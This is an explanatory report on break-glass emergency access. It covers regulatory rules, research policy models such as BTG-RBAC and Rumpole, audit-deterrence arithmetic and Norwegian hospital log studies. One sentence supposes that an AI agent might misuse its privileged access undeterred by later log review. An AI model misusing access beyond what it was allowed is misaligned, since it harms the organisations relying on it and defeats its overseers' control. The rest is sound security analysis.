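The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer systems in the financial sector. Its accompanying technical standards (European Union, 2024) require firms to grant powerful rights, including those for emergencies, "on a need-to-use or an ad-hoc basis". Firms under a simplified version of the rules must also log such access, according to Springlex's *Article 33 Access Control*, an online copy of the text. The standards require firms to update access rights at least once a year, or every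 six months for systems that support critical functions. These updates check who holds access but don't set a deadline for examining a particular emergency.

An emergency account of the kind Microsoft recommends may conflict with the European standards, because its rights are always active and the standards require access to be granted as needed. A bank could argue that it assigns the access only when someone opens the safe. Advisera's *Article 21*, another copy of the standards, also requires firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and to keep users identifiable "at all times". A bank with a shared emergency account would therefore need a reliable record of who took the key, or it could give each administrator a personal account.

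Norway's health-sector code gives individual staff the most freedom to act and has the most demanding follow-up rule. Normen's *Access control* (2015), a fact sheet that accompanies the code, lets organisations with suitable procedures allow authorised users to "grant themselves access" to patient records. A doctor can open information that a patient has asked to keep closed if the patient's life and health justify it. The user must document the reason, and the organisation must follow up each use "as a nonconformity".

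A nonconformity is a departure from normal requirements, which the organisation must record and deal with. The label means that someone should ask why the normal permissions failed to cover a legitimate need, and perhaps correct them, but it doesn't imply that the doctor did anything wrong. The fact sheet gives no deadline for this work, and a hospital where staff override the controls many times a day would struggle to do it properly.

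The table compares these rules with the Australian manual and with the policy of Fordham University in New York.

| Rule | Who may use emergency access | On what condition | Deadline for reviewing a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AC-3(10) | Roles the organisation chooses | Conditions the organisation chooses | None |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Left to the organisation | An emergency in which staff need patient information | None |
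| DORA technical standards | People the firm assigns | Need to use, or ad hoc | None |
| Normen | Authorised users, who can grant it to themselves | A documented need for the record | None, but every use needs follow-up |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Left to the organisation | Normal authentication is impossible | None |
| Fordham University | Staff whose emergency the security team has validated | Normal methods have failed and action is urgent | 24 hours |

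The conditions cover different kinds of exception. The Australian rule applies when the login system is down, but not when an approver is slow to respond or a working system has refused a request. Norway's code can cover a doctor whom the system has refused, because it depends on the doctor's need for the record. NIST's blanks allow either approach.

### A policy with a 24-hour deadline

Fordham University's *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy* (2023), last revised in March 2026, is more specific than any of the national or international rules. Staff may use emergency access only when the usual temporary methods have failed and they must act immediately. The university's information security office must confirm that the emergency is real before it grants access. The system logs everything, and the office changes the credentials immediately afterwards. Within 24 hours,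 the security office and the DevOps team, which in most organisations builds and runs software, must review every action.

Fordham's security office judges the request beforehand, so its emergency access is closer to just-in-time access with an urgent approval than to break-glass access in the strict sense. The prior review protects against an administrator who invents an emergency. But if the payment administrator worked at Fordham and nobody in the security office answered the phone, the administrator would have no authorised way to proceed under the policy. The credentials are stored in CyberArk, a commercial password vault, and the policy doesn't explain what staff should do if the vault is unavailable.

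With a 24-hour deadline, the review happens while people still remember what they did, and reviewers have a good chance of finding a new account or a weakened setting before anyone exploits it. But the review comes much too late to prevent damage that takes only minutes. If a member of the DevOps team used the access, that person's colleagues will help judge it. They are probably best able to understand the commands, but they may be reluctant to report a colleague, so the security office needs enough technical knowledge to reach its own view.

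## How can an override be written into an access policy?

Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have worked on a narrower alternative to unrestricted emergency accounts. In this approach, the access policy lists which refusals a user may override and what the user must do in return. A nurse could then open one patient's medication list in an emergency without gaining an administrator's powers.

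This works only while the software that evaluates the policy is running, so an organisation still needs a separate way to get access when that software is down.

### A third answer, with duties attached

An ordinary access policy returns "permit" or "deny" for each request. In *Break the Glass policies*, Chadwick (2009) asked the committee behind XACML, a widely used language for writing access policies, to add a third answer, which would mean that the user does not have access but will get it if they break the glass. The application could then warn users that they will be held accountable for breaking the glass, and let them go ahead or turn back.

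In symbols, the policy becomes a function d that takes a user u, an action a and an object o:

d(u, a, o) = (answer, duties), where the answer is permit, override or deny.

Researchers use the term "obligation" for something that must happen when the policy returns a particular result. Software can carry out some obligations, such as writing a log entry, emailing a manager or closing the access after 30 minutes. The user must carry out others, such as giving a reason or explaining the decision to a reviewer later.

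If an obligation is due before access, the system can refuse access until someone meets it. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) requires the system to deny access if it cannot fulfil every obligation. This rule prevents unlogged overrides, but if one of the obligations is to send an email, a broken mail server could lock a doctor out of a record. A hospital would do better to make access conditional only on essential obligations, such as the log entry.

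The system cannot enforce an obligation that falls due later, such as a written explanation the next morning, by refusing access, because the user has already seen the record. It can only respond if the user misses the deadline, for example by alerting a manager or suspending the user's right to override.

### Povey's optimistic security

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argued that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. In Povey's example, an employee with a deadline comes in early and finds that the printer's settings have changed and the administrator is away. Employees should not normally edit those settings, but refusing access here means the employee misses the deadline.

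Povey divided users' actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the rules forbid; and questionable ones, which may be reasonable but need rights the user does not normally have. An "optimistic" system allows questionable actions and leaves an administrator to judge them afterwards. To limit the harm, Povey required the system to be able to reverse any such action. It must also record what happened and how to undo it in a log where users can add entries but not change existing ones.

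Povey built a prototype called tudo for Solaris, a Unix operating system. It intercepted programs' requests to read or change files, checked them against a policy and saved a copy of a file before a program changed it. If the policy required an action to be reversible and tudo could not reverse it, the action failed. When the space for logs and copies ran low, tudo stopped the session and undid the session's changes, so that a user could not act unrecorded by filling the disk.

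Povey acknowledged that reversal has limits. If a user loosens the permissions on the system's password file, an administrator can restore them but can never be sure what the user did in the meantime. The prototype covered only files, and Povey left open how to undo a message sent over a network.

Reversal helps even less when someone misuses access to read records, because a rollback can't undo the disclosure. This is a problem in health care, which Povey suggested as a setting where optimistic access might be worthwhile because the work is urgent and collaborative. Much of the harm from misuse there comes from people seeing records they shouldn't.

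### BTG-RBAC

Role-based access control (RBAC) gives permissions to job roles, such as nurse or doctor, instead of to individuals. In *How to securely break into RBAC*, Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009) proposed BTG-RBAC, for "break the glass", which adds the third answer to the standard version of RBAC. Brucker and Petritsch credit Rissanen and colleagues with an earlier third answer, called "possibility-with-override". The main contribution of BTG-RBAC was to build the override into a standard model, with rules for who may break the glass, who may then use the emergency access and when that access ends.

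*Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, a doctoral thesis (Ferreira, 2010), sets out the full model. The policy engine, the software that evaluates requests, stores a variable that is false until someone breaks the glass and true afterwards. When a doctor asks for a restricted report, the engine returns "override" if a rule would permit the request with the variable set to true and the doctor is allowed to break the glass. If the doctor accepts, the engine sets the variable to true and the application carries out the obligations. The application then repeats the original request, which the engine now permits.

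The policy writer chooses how much access each override gives, and to whom. In BTG-RBAC, a variable might cover one role reading one record for 30 minutes, or every role with override rights over that record for a whole day. The broader override works like a hotel fire door, where one guest breaks the glass and everyone can leave. The variable can reset after a set time, after a set number of uses or when an authorised person resets it.

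Because these variables apply to roles, one nurse who breaks the glass may open the record to every nurse in the same role, and the others would see no warning. A safer policy would therefore tie the variable to one person, or log both the override and every reading of the record while it is in effect.

Ferreira built a working prototype in three months in 2008, with access to university student records as the scenario. Professors could read confidential records, lecturers could override a refusal, and students could do neither. Resetting the glass by hand was too tedious, so the public version reset itself after a few seconds.

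A pilot followed at Hospital S. João in Porto, where Ferreira analysed eight months of use from May 2009. Doctors outside an authorised group of 11 had to give a reason before opening a report with genetic information, and they turned back in about 44% of the recorded cases. The hospital added this step to its existing record system, with an audit table and a weekly email to its clinical board. The pilot tested the warning and the log with real doctors, but Ferreira left the full model, with its variables and resets, for future work.

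### Layered emergency policies

Brucker and Petritsch, who worked at the software company SAP, wanted to replace the temporary, more powerful accounts that break-glass products usually issued. They attached overrides to individual permissions and grouped the permissions into emergency levels. Each level allows everything the normal policy allows, and something more. If P₀ is the set of all sequences of actions that the normal policy allows, and P₁ and P₂ are the sets for a low and a high emergency level, then

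P₀ ⊂ P₁ ⊂ P₂.

Declaring an emergency therefore never takes away anyone's existing rights. A separate set of access rules determines who can switch the levels on and off.

When a request arrives, the software tries the normal policy first and then the active levels, starting with those closest to normal. It applies the first one that permits the request, along with that level's obligations, so someone who needs a small exception does not take on the duties of a large one. However, levels can branch rather than follow a single order. If two levels are equally close to normal and permit the same request with different obligations, the result depends on how the programmer happened to order them. A hospital should check for such ties in advance, since one level might alert a supervisor and the other might not.

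Asking the user to confirm is an obligation, so a policy can leave it out. For example, a policy could let staff open records without a prompt during a declared disaster. Whoever declares the disaster, rather than each nurse, then decides that there is an emergency.

Brucker and Petritsch implemented the design in XACML and Java and illustrated it with a small medical-records example. Their implementation shows that layered overrides can run on standard tools, but it doesn't show how hospital staff would use them.

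### Missing and conflicting evidence

A policy can also account for missing or conflicting information. *Rumpole* (Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman, 2014) points out that earlier break-glass languages treat a lack of evidence for an emergency as meaning that there is none. Its policy language, also called Rumpole, can distinguish "there is no emergency" from "it is unknown whether there is one". It can also represent conflicts, such as when the staff roster lists a nurse as off duty but the door system shows that the nurse has just entered the ward.

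The policy can then match the nurse's duties to the evidence for an emergency. If that evidence is clear, the nurse might only have to confirm. If it is missing or contradictory, the policy could require a detailed reason or bring in a second member of staff. Marinovic's thesis, also titled *Rumpole* (2011), adds obligations that trigger a further action when someone fails to meet them. For example, if the nurse has not filed an explanation by morning, the system could notify a manager.

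Marinovic demonstrated the approach by writing a policy for the override provisions of the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs the use of health information in the United States. This is good evidence that Rumpole can express realistic rules. We learn less from it about whether a hospital could supply the evidence the rules need, or how much staff would tolerate being given extra duties because a roster was out of date.

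### Detectable decryption

All these models assume that requests go through the policy engine. Someone who controls the underlying database can read the data directly. Encryption prevents this, but it also locks out an owner who has lost the key.

Scafuro's *Break-Glass Encryption* (2019) describes a scheme for cloud storage that lets someone break a file's encryption once, in an emergency, without the key. If the cloud company does this without the owner's permission, the owner can detect it and prove it to others. If the owner requests the break, the company learns nothing about the file's contents.

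The scheme assumes hardware tokens that the company cannot tamper with. Scafuro offered it to prove that such encryption is possible, not as a practical product. The scheme comes close to the broken glass of a fire alarm, because the evidence of access doesn't depend on a log the company keeps. But the owner of a medical file would find out only after the company was able to read it.

### Evidence from medical sensors

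*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, March 2026) describes a system that tries to confirm there is an emergency before it releases any records. A clinician logs in, identifies the patient biometrically and connects devices that measure signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Software applies fixed tests to the readings to infer a condition, such as a stroke, and looks up which categories of past treatment are relevant to it. An outside authority then checks the request and signs a digital token that names the clinician, the patient, the permitted categories and an expiry time. The record system releases only episodes of care whose labels match those categories.

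Muslim and Grégoire tested the disclosure step on synthetic records for six kinds of emergency. The system released between 7% (for low blood sugar) and 22% (for trauma) of the items in a 500-item record, and between 4.5% and 14.6% of those in a 1,000-item record. These figures don't show whether a doctor would have needed the withheld items. For example, an allergy noted during a mislabelled episode would stay hidden.

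Software judges each request before the clinician sees anything, so this is closer to just-in-time access with automatic approval than to break-the-glass access, which is what Muslim and Grégoire call it. A follow-up to Chadwick's message describes a similar approach at the US Department of Defense, where a system component judged the operational need, and contrasts it with letting the user decide. Automatic judgement makes it harder to invent an emergency, but the sensors, the network and the outside authority all have to work. It also covers only emergencies that the sensors can recognise, and a suicidal patient may have a normal heart rate and blood oxygen level.

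### A small policy, worked through

Suppose a nurse works on a surgical ward, and a patient from the heart ward collapses in the corridor outside. The patient's record includes a medication list and a psychiatric note that the patient has asked the hospital to seal. Ferreira describes a similar arrangement in Britain's National Health Service, where breaking a seal alerts a privacy officer. The hospital could adopt this policy:

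| Request | Answer | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse reads the medication list of a patient on the nurse's own ward | Permit | Log the reading |
| A nurse reads the medication list of a patient on another ward | Override | Give a reason, log the reading, alert the patient's ward, close after 30 minutes |
| A duty doctor reads a sealed psychiatric note | Override | Give a reason, log the reading, alert the privacy officer, close after 30 minutes |
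| A nurse reads a sealed psychiatric note | Deny, unless a duty doctor has broken the seal | Log the attempt or reading |
| Anyone deletes a note or changes the access log | Deny, with no override | Log the attempt, alert the security team |

At 2:10 a.m. the nurse asks for the medication list. The patient is on another ward, so the engine returns "override". The nurse selects "immediate danger to the patient" and confirms. The system writes the log entry, alerts the heart ward and opens the list to this nurse until 2:40. Other nurses on the surgical ward still get the warning if they try to open it.

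The list does not explain the collapse, so the nurse tries to open the sealed note. The engine denies the request and offers no override, because this policy doesn't let nurses break a seal. The nurse calls the duty doctor, who breaks the seal at 2:15. The nurse can then read the note too, until 2:45, and the system logs each reading separately. If either of them tried to delete the note or remove a log entry, the engine would refuse, whatever reason they gave.

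The weak point is that the duty doctor may not answer. Under Brucker and Petritsch's design, the hospital could add an emergency level that lets nurses break seals during a major incident. This would not help when one patient collapses on an ordinary night, unless someone was available to activate the level. The hospital could instead let nurses break seals at any time, with stricter duties, but this would somewhat weaken the protection for patients who asked for the seal because they did not trust the staff with the note.

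Under Muslim and Grégoire's framework, by contrast, if the patient's blood oxygen was low, the system would release episodes with labels relevant to that condition. The psychiatric note would probably stay closed, even if it mentioned a drug that explained the collapse. If its label did match, the system would release it despite the seal, because patients' consent choices don't affect what the framework discloses in an emergency.

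### What the policy can and cannot guarantee

A policy like this one can guarantee that the system records every override if all requests go through the engine, access requires a log entry, and nobody can alter the log. It can also limit what each override gives access to. Muslim and Grégoire formally state one such limit, which is that every episode the system releases has at least one label within the scope of the signed token. This limit depends on the labels being correct and the record system being trustworthy, and they assume that the record system is.

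No policy of this kind can guarantee that the emergency was real. If the patient were asleep on the heart ward and the nurse were a curious neighbour, the nurse could still select the same reason at 2:10, and the engine would return the same answer and write the same log entry. Sensor readings are harder to fake than a reason on a form, but they only show that a patient is ill, not that this clinician needs the record to help. According to the follow-up to Chadwick's message, the hospital trials showed that audit and later checks are necessary.

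Rules with no override bring the opposite risk, because a mistake in one leaves staff with no authorised way round it. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) compared absolute "deny" rules, which a person or a language model had written from the text of an organisation's policy, with five public test policies. Of 23 rules that one of the researchers based on explicit restrictions in the text, 16 blocked at least one request that the full policy allowed. For three language models, the figure was 63 out of 109.

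Usually, this happened because a restriction in one section did not mention permissions in another. In the hospital, a section on psychiatry might say that only psychiatric staff may read sealed notes, while a section on night cover also lets the duty doctor read them. Someone who turned the psychiatry restriction into an absolute rule would lock the duty doctor out. Without further checks, the four sets of rules would have blocked between 16% and 78% of what the policies allowed. Another 12 of the models' rules matched no possible request, so they had no effect.

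Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found these errors by checking each rule against every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy. A hospital could run the same check before making any refusal absolute. But the check compares a rule only with what the policy already allows, so it would not reveal an emergency that the people who wrote the policy didn't foresee.

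## Can review after the fact replace approval beforehand?

An access policy can't tell a real emergency from an invented one, so someone has to read the log afterwards and judge. By then, a nurse who opened a neighbour's record out of curiosity has already seen it. The case for relying on later review is therefore mainly that it deters misuse, since a nurse who expects to be asked about a record may not open it.

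### The deterrence condition

Let r be the chance that someone reviews a given override, d the chance that the review detects misuse, P the penalty, and G the gain from misuse, measured in the same units as the penalty. For a person who cares only about these quantities, misuse doesn't pay if

r × d × P > G.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. An organisation can raise it by reviewing more overrides, reviewing them more carefully or punishing misuse more severely.

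As an illustration, suppose a hospital's reviewers can check 50 overrides a week, chosen at random, and detect half of the misuse they check. The penalty is 20 times the gain. If staff make N overrides a week, then r is 50/N, and the expected penalty is

(50/N) × 0.5 × 20G = (500/N) × G.

This is more than the gain only if staff make fewer than 500 overrides a week.

| Overrides a week | Chance of review | Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty |
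|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 10% | 2 times the gain |
| 500 | 10% | 5% | Equal to the gain |
| 1,000 | 5% | 2.5% | Half the gain |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 1.25% | A quarter of the gain |

The number of checks and the penalty are the same in every row, so rising use alone weakens the control meant to limit it. The hospital could pass 500 overrides a week for innocent reasons, such as opening a new ward or having access rules so poor that staff must override them to do their jobs. Beyond that point, the expected gain from misuse exceeds the expected penalty, and any extra misuse adds to the total, making review of each case even less likely. At 1,000 overrides a week, the hospital would need more than 100 checks a week, or a penalty of more than 40 times the gain, to restore deterrence.

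It could also choose its checks better. Suppose software flags the 200 most unusual of 2,000 overrides, and 80% of the misuse is among them. If reviewers make all 50 of their checks within those 200, they check 20% of all misuse and catch 10%, so the expected penalty is twice the gain again. This works until staff learn to make misuse look ordinary.

### Models of auditing

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) describes a model of break-glass access that Zhao and Johnson published in 2008. In the model, employees may violate an access policy at their own discretion, for instance in a hospital emergency, and the organisation audits these escalations. The organisation commits to an audit policy first, and employees then respond in whatever way serves them best. Zhao and Johnson worked out by hand the best audit policy for particular assumptions about what each side gains and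 loses.

Blocki and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any such assumptions. In their model, an auditor faces n possible violations, such as n accesses to patient records, and can check only one. The auditor announces the probability pᵢ of checking each case i, and a punishment x between 0 and 1. An employee who knows these numbers then chooses the most rewarding violation. If it is worth Uᵘ to the employee when nobody checks it and Uᵃ when somebody does, the employee can expect

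p × (Uᵃ − x) + (1 − p) × Uᵘ.

If the employee keeps the full gain G even when caught, this simplifies to G − px. The employee then expects to lose from misuse when px is greater than G, which is the deterrence condition for reviewers who never miss anything.

The organisation also incurs a loss, ax, that rises with the punishment whether or not anyone misbehaves. Blocki and colleagues give the example of a hospital where high fines make staff fearful and they get less done. Without this loss, the hospital could save money by checking almost nothing and threatening ruinous penalties. The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about crime in 1968, balancing the harm from crime against the costs of catching and punishing offenders.

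Blocki and colleagues' main result is an algorithm that finds a policy within any chosen distance ε of the best one. Standard methods for this kind of problem don't work because the best punishment depends on the audit probabilities and vice versa. For each violation the employee might choose, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n⁵K + n⁴ log(1/ε), where n is the number of separate overrides and K is the number of digits of precision in the inputs. Theorists consider this efficient, but for 500 overrides n⁵ is about 31 trillion, so a hospital would probably have to group similar cases.

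The algorithm finds the best policy for employees who behave as the model assumes, but real employees may not. The model also assumes that a check always reveals misuse, and that unchecked violations come to light anyway through a regulator or a journalist. Few hospitals can count on either. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) relaxes other assumptions, allowing a different punishment for each kind of violation and several auditors who can each check only certain cases. Imperfect checking remains difficult, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists "noisy or partial verification" as an open problem for its own model.

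### What happens to hospital logs

Norwegian hospitals have in effect tested whether review can replace prior restriction. Norway's data protection authority reported that health organisations defended giving staff wide access by arguing that logs protected privacy well enough, according to *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to patient records (Hystad, 2014). But when the health inspectorate, Helsetilsynet, examined two large hospital trusts in 2006, it found that clinical staff who snooped ran little risk of getting caught (*Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*).

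Andresen (2011) interviewed four people at one hospital trust in 2009, including its head of security and a senior doctor, for *Tilgang til og videreformidling av helseopplysninger*, a doctoral thesis on the handling of health information. The trust was supposed to follow up every emergency override, but staff made too many for this to be feasible. It properly investigated an override only when it had a specific suspicion or a patient asked about a particular employee. The head of security guessed that patients prompted 80% to 90% of log investigations.

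Staff had to type a reason for each override, but many typed something useless, such as "health care for the patient", "idiot" or random characters. One employee opened their own record, which the trust forbade, and explained that they wanted to test whether anyone was watching. The senior doctor had seen the entry and showed it to Andresen. But staff can find out how likely review is through tests like this, and will change their behaviour if it is unlikely.

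Oslo University Hospital, whose staff look at patient records more than 100 million times a year, tried to find misuse with software. *Mønstergjenkjenningsprosjektet ved Oslo universitetssykehus*, a presentation by project leader Grimnes, describes finding misuse through random checks as luck. Patients' complaints seldom led to anything. Checking who had opened the records of well-known people worked best, but did nothing for the average patient.

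The pilot analysed about 7.3 million accesses from two of the hospital's sites between July and December 2011, counting an employee's repeated looks at the same patient within an hour as one. The software compared each access with normal practice and gave unusual ones a higher score. For example, an access scored higher if the patient was a colleague, the access fell outside the period of treatment, or the employee's department seldom dealt with such patients. It scored lower if the employee then wrote something in the record. The project team had defined 17 patterns of suspicious access and tested eight of them.

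According to Hystad, who cites the pilot's final report, 150 accesses, about one in 49,000, received especially high scores. Grimnes says the team showed 33 accesses to the heads of clinics, who pursued 29. Not all 29 were unauthorised, though the pilot provided grounds for a written warning.

The pilot shows that software can reduce millions of entries to a number that managers can examine, and managers found most of the selected cases worth pursuing. But the pilot doesn't show how much misuse the software missed, which is what matters for deterrence. In Andresen's 2007 national survey, 3.5% of respondents admitted to snooping in the previous two weeks. At a hospital with 20,000 staff, that rate would mean about 700 people every two weeks. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered only doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, and the pilot covered only part of the hospital.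 But even if the true rate were a tenth as high, 29 cases in six months would be a small fraction of the misuse.

Better software may help with review, but it needs testing on real logs. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) argues that break-glass access produces too much data for people to sort legitimate uses from misuse by hand. In the paper's best tests, 99.8% of the accesses flagged as malicious were malicious, but the logs were simulated. False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in a real hospital, where misuse is a tiny share of all accesses. If software wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate accesses, 7.3 million accesses would produce about 7,300 false alarms.

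### Logging also discourages legitimate use

A nurse with a good reason to open a record may still worry about having to defend it. Suppose reviewers wrongly condemn a share f of the legitimate overrides they check, and the nurse personally gains B from opening the record. A self-interested nurse will leave it closed if the expected penalty, r × f × P, is greater than B. B may be small, since most of the benefit goes to the patient. In the earlier illustration with 250 overrides a week, if reviewers wrongly condemn one legitimate override in 20, an honest nurse's expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.05 × 20G = 0.2G, or a fifth of what a snooper gains. Tougher penalties and more frequent checks deter snoopers, but they also raise the expected penalty for honest nurses.

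Andresen's survey provides some evidence of the effect. It went to 700 people, and 57.4% replied. Of the respondents, 15.6% had at some point left information unread because they feared or disliked the idea that the system might log them. Most of this restraint was desirable, since 76.7% of this group had left alone information they didn't need. But 35.9% of the group had not read something they thought they should have. Andresen puts this at 5.1% of all respondents. (The percentages multiply to 5.6%, so some people may have skipped a question.)

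Hystad reports a higher figure from a 2011 survey of 264 health workers at Oslo University Hospital by three master's students, Økland, Haumann and Christiansen. In that survey, 14.7% agreed slightly or completely that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading confidential information they should have read for professional reasons. The two surveys differ too much to show that the problem nearly tripled in four years. Andresen asked people in three occupations across the country whether they had ever held back in this way, whereas the students asked staff at one hospital how far they agreed with a statement, and counted slight agreement.

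Both surveys are self-reported, and neither measured harm to patients. In Andresen's survey, about 12% of respondents said they had refrained from reading something they didn't need, more than twice the share who said they had left something important unread. That difference doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the harm, because a missed drug allergy can do far more damage than a glance at a colleague's record.

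The survey also suggests that deterrence depends largely on employees believing that someone is watching. About 70 of the roughly 400 respondents (17.6%) admitted to having snooped at least once. Only four said that security, IT or privacy staff had ever asked them why they had opened a record, and only one said that a line manager had. Even if all five were snoopers, at most about 7% of snoopers had been questioned. The penalty would have to be more than 14 times the gain to deter someone who knew those odds, and Andresen's interviews suggest that penalties were usually mild or absent. Logging nevertheless held many people back, probably because they overestimated the chance of getting caught or disliked the idea of being watched. A hospital can benefit from that impression for a while without reviewing much, but the impression may not last if many employees snoop and nobody questions them.

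### Where review cannot replace approval

Review after the fact can't undo some harms, such as the disclosure of a diagnosis or a death from the wrong dose. The prospect of review helps with these only if it deters people from causing the harm in the first place. Deterrence does little about accidents, because an administrator who mistypes a command isn't weighing a penalty against a gain. A second person who checks the command beforehand might catch the mistake.

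Review after the fact is less likely to deter people who don't fear the penalty. An employee who has already resigned has less to lose than one who hopes for promotion. An intruder using a stolen account may be in another country, and the hospital will first suspect the account's owner. Someone who expects to make a lot of money by selling a database may accept a penalty that would deter a nosy colleague. The threat of dismissal also has no obvious effect on an AI agent, so reviewing its logs may not deter it from misusing its access.

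Review after the fact depends on logs, but privileged access can include the power to reduce logging, and even a log nobody has tampered with can leave out what reviewers need. According to Norsk helsenett, which runs digital services for Norwegian health care, the law requires logs of access to patient records to include at least the identity and organisation of the person who opened the record, the basis for access and the period of access. A reviewer with only those details could not tell whether a doctor had read one allergy or ten years of psychiatric notes.

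At the trust Andresen studied, the systems for laboratory results and X-rays kept no access logs. Nurses sometimes wrote notes under a colleague's login because switching users took too long. They added their own initials to the notes, but the access log showed the colleague's name. An investigator who trusted that log could accuse the wrong person, a danger that also arose in the British Post Office scandal.

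Reviewers can depend on the people they review. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* notes that some organisations require managers to audit only their direct reports. A head of surgery, for example, may need the surgeon under review on the rota next week. Andresen makes a related point about hospitals that leave awkward facts out of patients' records. The institution that is supposed to uncover the problem may have its own unspoken reasons not to.

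Prior approval shares this last weakness, since an approver may depend on the requester too. It also can't stop an administrator who can switch off the approval system. Its advantage is that a refusal prevents the harm even if the requester doesn't fear punishment and nobody reads the log.

### Approval beforehand also fails

Defenders of later review can reply that this comparison overstates how well approval works. Approvers who are tired of routine requests or afraid of a manager may approve everything, and automatic approval can't account for situations its designers didn't foresee. An approver with two minutes to decide in an emergency may know less than a reviewer who can look at everything the requester did and ask colleagues about it the next day.

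Delay and refusal also do harm. In Andresen's survey, 26.5% of respondents said that limits on their access had been a real obstacle to their work, and half of these had experienced this in the previous two months. That 26.5% is about five times the share who had left needed information unread because of logging. The two questions measured different things, but the answers suggest that restricting access in advance hinders many more people than logging it does.

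Hystad also cites a study by Faxvaag and colleagues (2011), in which 37% of 206 hospital workers said access controls led them to postpone work. A quarter said they had not looked at a patient's record before providing care. Slow logins, rather than stricter approval, may explain some of this.

Staff and managers also look for ways to avoid an inconvenient check. According to Andresen, inspectors found in 2006 that Akershus University Hospital had deliberately given staff wide access so that they wouldn't constantly need to authorise themselves. As a result, there was no meaningful check beforehand and no short list of exceptions to review afterwards. A hospital that demands approval for every unusual access may end up with the same problem if its managers respond to complaints by making that access routine.

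The choice therefore depends on what the action can do. Suppose one in 1,000 requests is misuse that later review would neither deter nor repair, and an approver would stop 60% of it. For every 1,000 requests, approval then prevents 0.6 cases of misuse on average and delays 999 legitimate users. Ignoring the approvers' time, approval is worthwhile only if one case of misuse does more than 1,665 times as much harm as one delay. Deleting a company's only copy of its customer database could easily meet that test if the delay is a few minutes. Reading a medication list probably would not, because a delay might injure the patient. If the approvers are so tired that they stop only 6% of misuse, one case must do more than 16,650 times as much harm as one delay.

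## When do emergency paths become routine?

Reviewing overrides afterward deters misuse only while they are rare enough for someone to check a reasonable share of them. In normalization, a path meant for rare exceptions becomes an ordinary way of working. Access logs from Norwegian hospitals show how far this can go.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed logs from a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used the exceptions too often, and across too much of the hospital's work, for them to be considered exceptional. They also judged that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible, because it was huge and staff either picked a standard reason or typed one that explained little.

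### Two ways round the same refusal

Hystad explains that record systems in Norwegian hospitals generally offer two kinds of override. The general exception is for access that is lawful and normal from the user's point of view but that the people who wrote the access rules did not foresee. Emergency access takes its Norwegian name from the legal principle of necessity, under which a person may escape punishment for an otherwise illegal act. Emergency access usually has extra safeguards. A doctor may have to type a reason, re-enter a password and repeat the override for each part of the record, and the access may end after a set time.

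In one month, staff at eight hospitals in Central Norway used the general exception 54,096 times and emergency access 67 times, a ratio of about 800 to one. Hystad reports these figures from Røstad's 2009 thesis.

Hystad gives these counts as 17% and 0.07% of all record accesses, but the two percentages can't refer to the same total. 54,096 is 17% of about 318,000, while 67 is 0.07% of only about 96,000. One of these totals may be of something else, such as patients. The ratio of 800 to one doesn't depend on either total, but it is valid only if both counts are of the same thing.

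Emergency access stayed rare, at about eight uses per hospital a month, while staff used the lighter general exception for routine access. The extra steps probably explain part of the difference, since a nurse who can pick a reason from a list has little need to go through a longer procedure. Staff could also expect questions after using emergency access, because the Norwegian health-sector code requires hospitals to follow up each use as a nonconformity, according to *Fact sheet 14 Access control*. The counts don't show which factor mattered more. The general exception may also have kept emergency access from becoming routine. If a hospital removed the general exception without changing its access rules, staff would still need the records, and emergency access would be the only authorised way to get them.

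This division makes the emergency log easy to review, since one person could read its 67 entries in a day or two. The 54,096 general exceptions are harder to review, and a snooper would naturally choose that busier path.

A project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found a similar rate. The general exception accounted for about 15% of all the documents that staff opened to read or write. A third of the heaviest users did not deliberately choose a reason. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half found the exception irritating, and the other half said that you get used to it.

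Hospitals often keep review manageable by checking only the exception logs. But Rikshospitalet's staff made more than a million lookups in October 2010, so if 15% were exceptions, reviewers would have had about 150,000 entries to read for that month. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) describes another way to narrow the search, motivated by the large logs at hospitals such as those of the University of Michigan Health System, which recorded more than 4 million accesses in a week. Software looks for an explanation of each access, and people review only the accesses it can't explain. This seems a better filter than the exception log when most exceptions have an ordinary explanation.

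### Better rules, and 33,577 exceptions

Røstad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, concluded that hospitals should tailor access to the course of a patient's care. Norway's standard for electronic records had called for something similar since 2001. Under "decision-based" access, a decision about treatment opens the record to the people who will carry it out. In the standard's example, a surgeon performs an operation and orders a check-up for a year later. When the patient returns, that order lets another doctor in the surgical department open the record without an override.

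Sørlandet Hospital, a hospital trust in southern Norway, switched to decision-based access on 27 October 2012, when its record system had 6,576 users. Hystad obtained its exception logs for August and September 2013, when staff still used exceptions 33,577 times, or about 550 times a day. Only about three of those a day were emergency accesses.

| Reason that staff selected | Uses in two months | Share |
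|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Inquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Request for documents from public bodies, legal bodies or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

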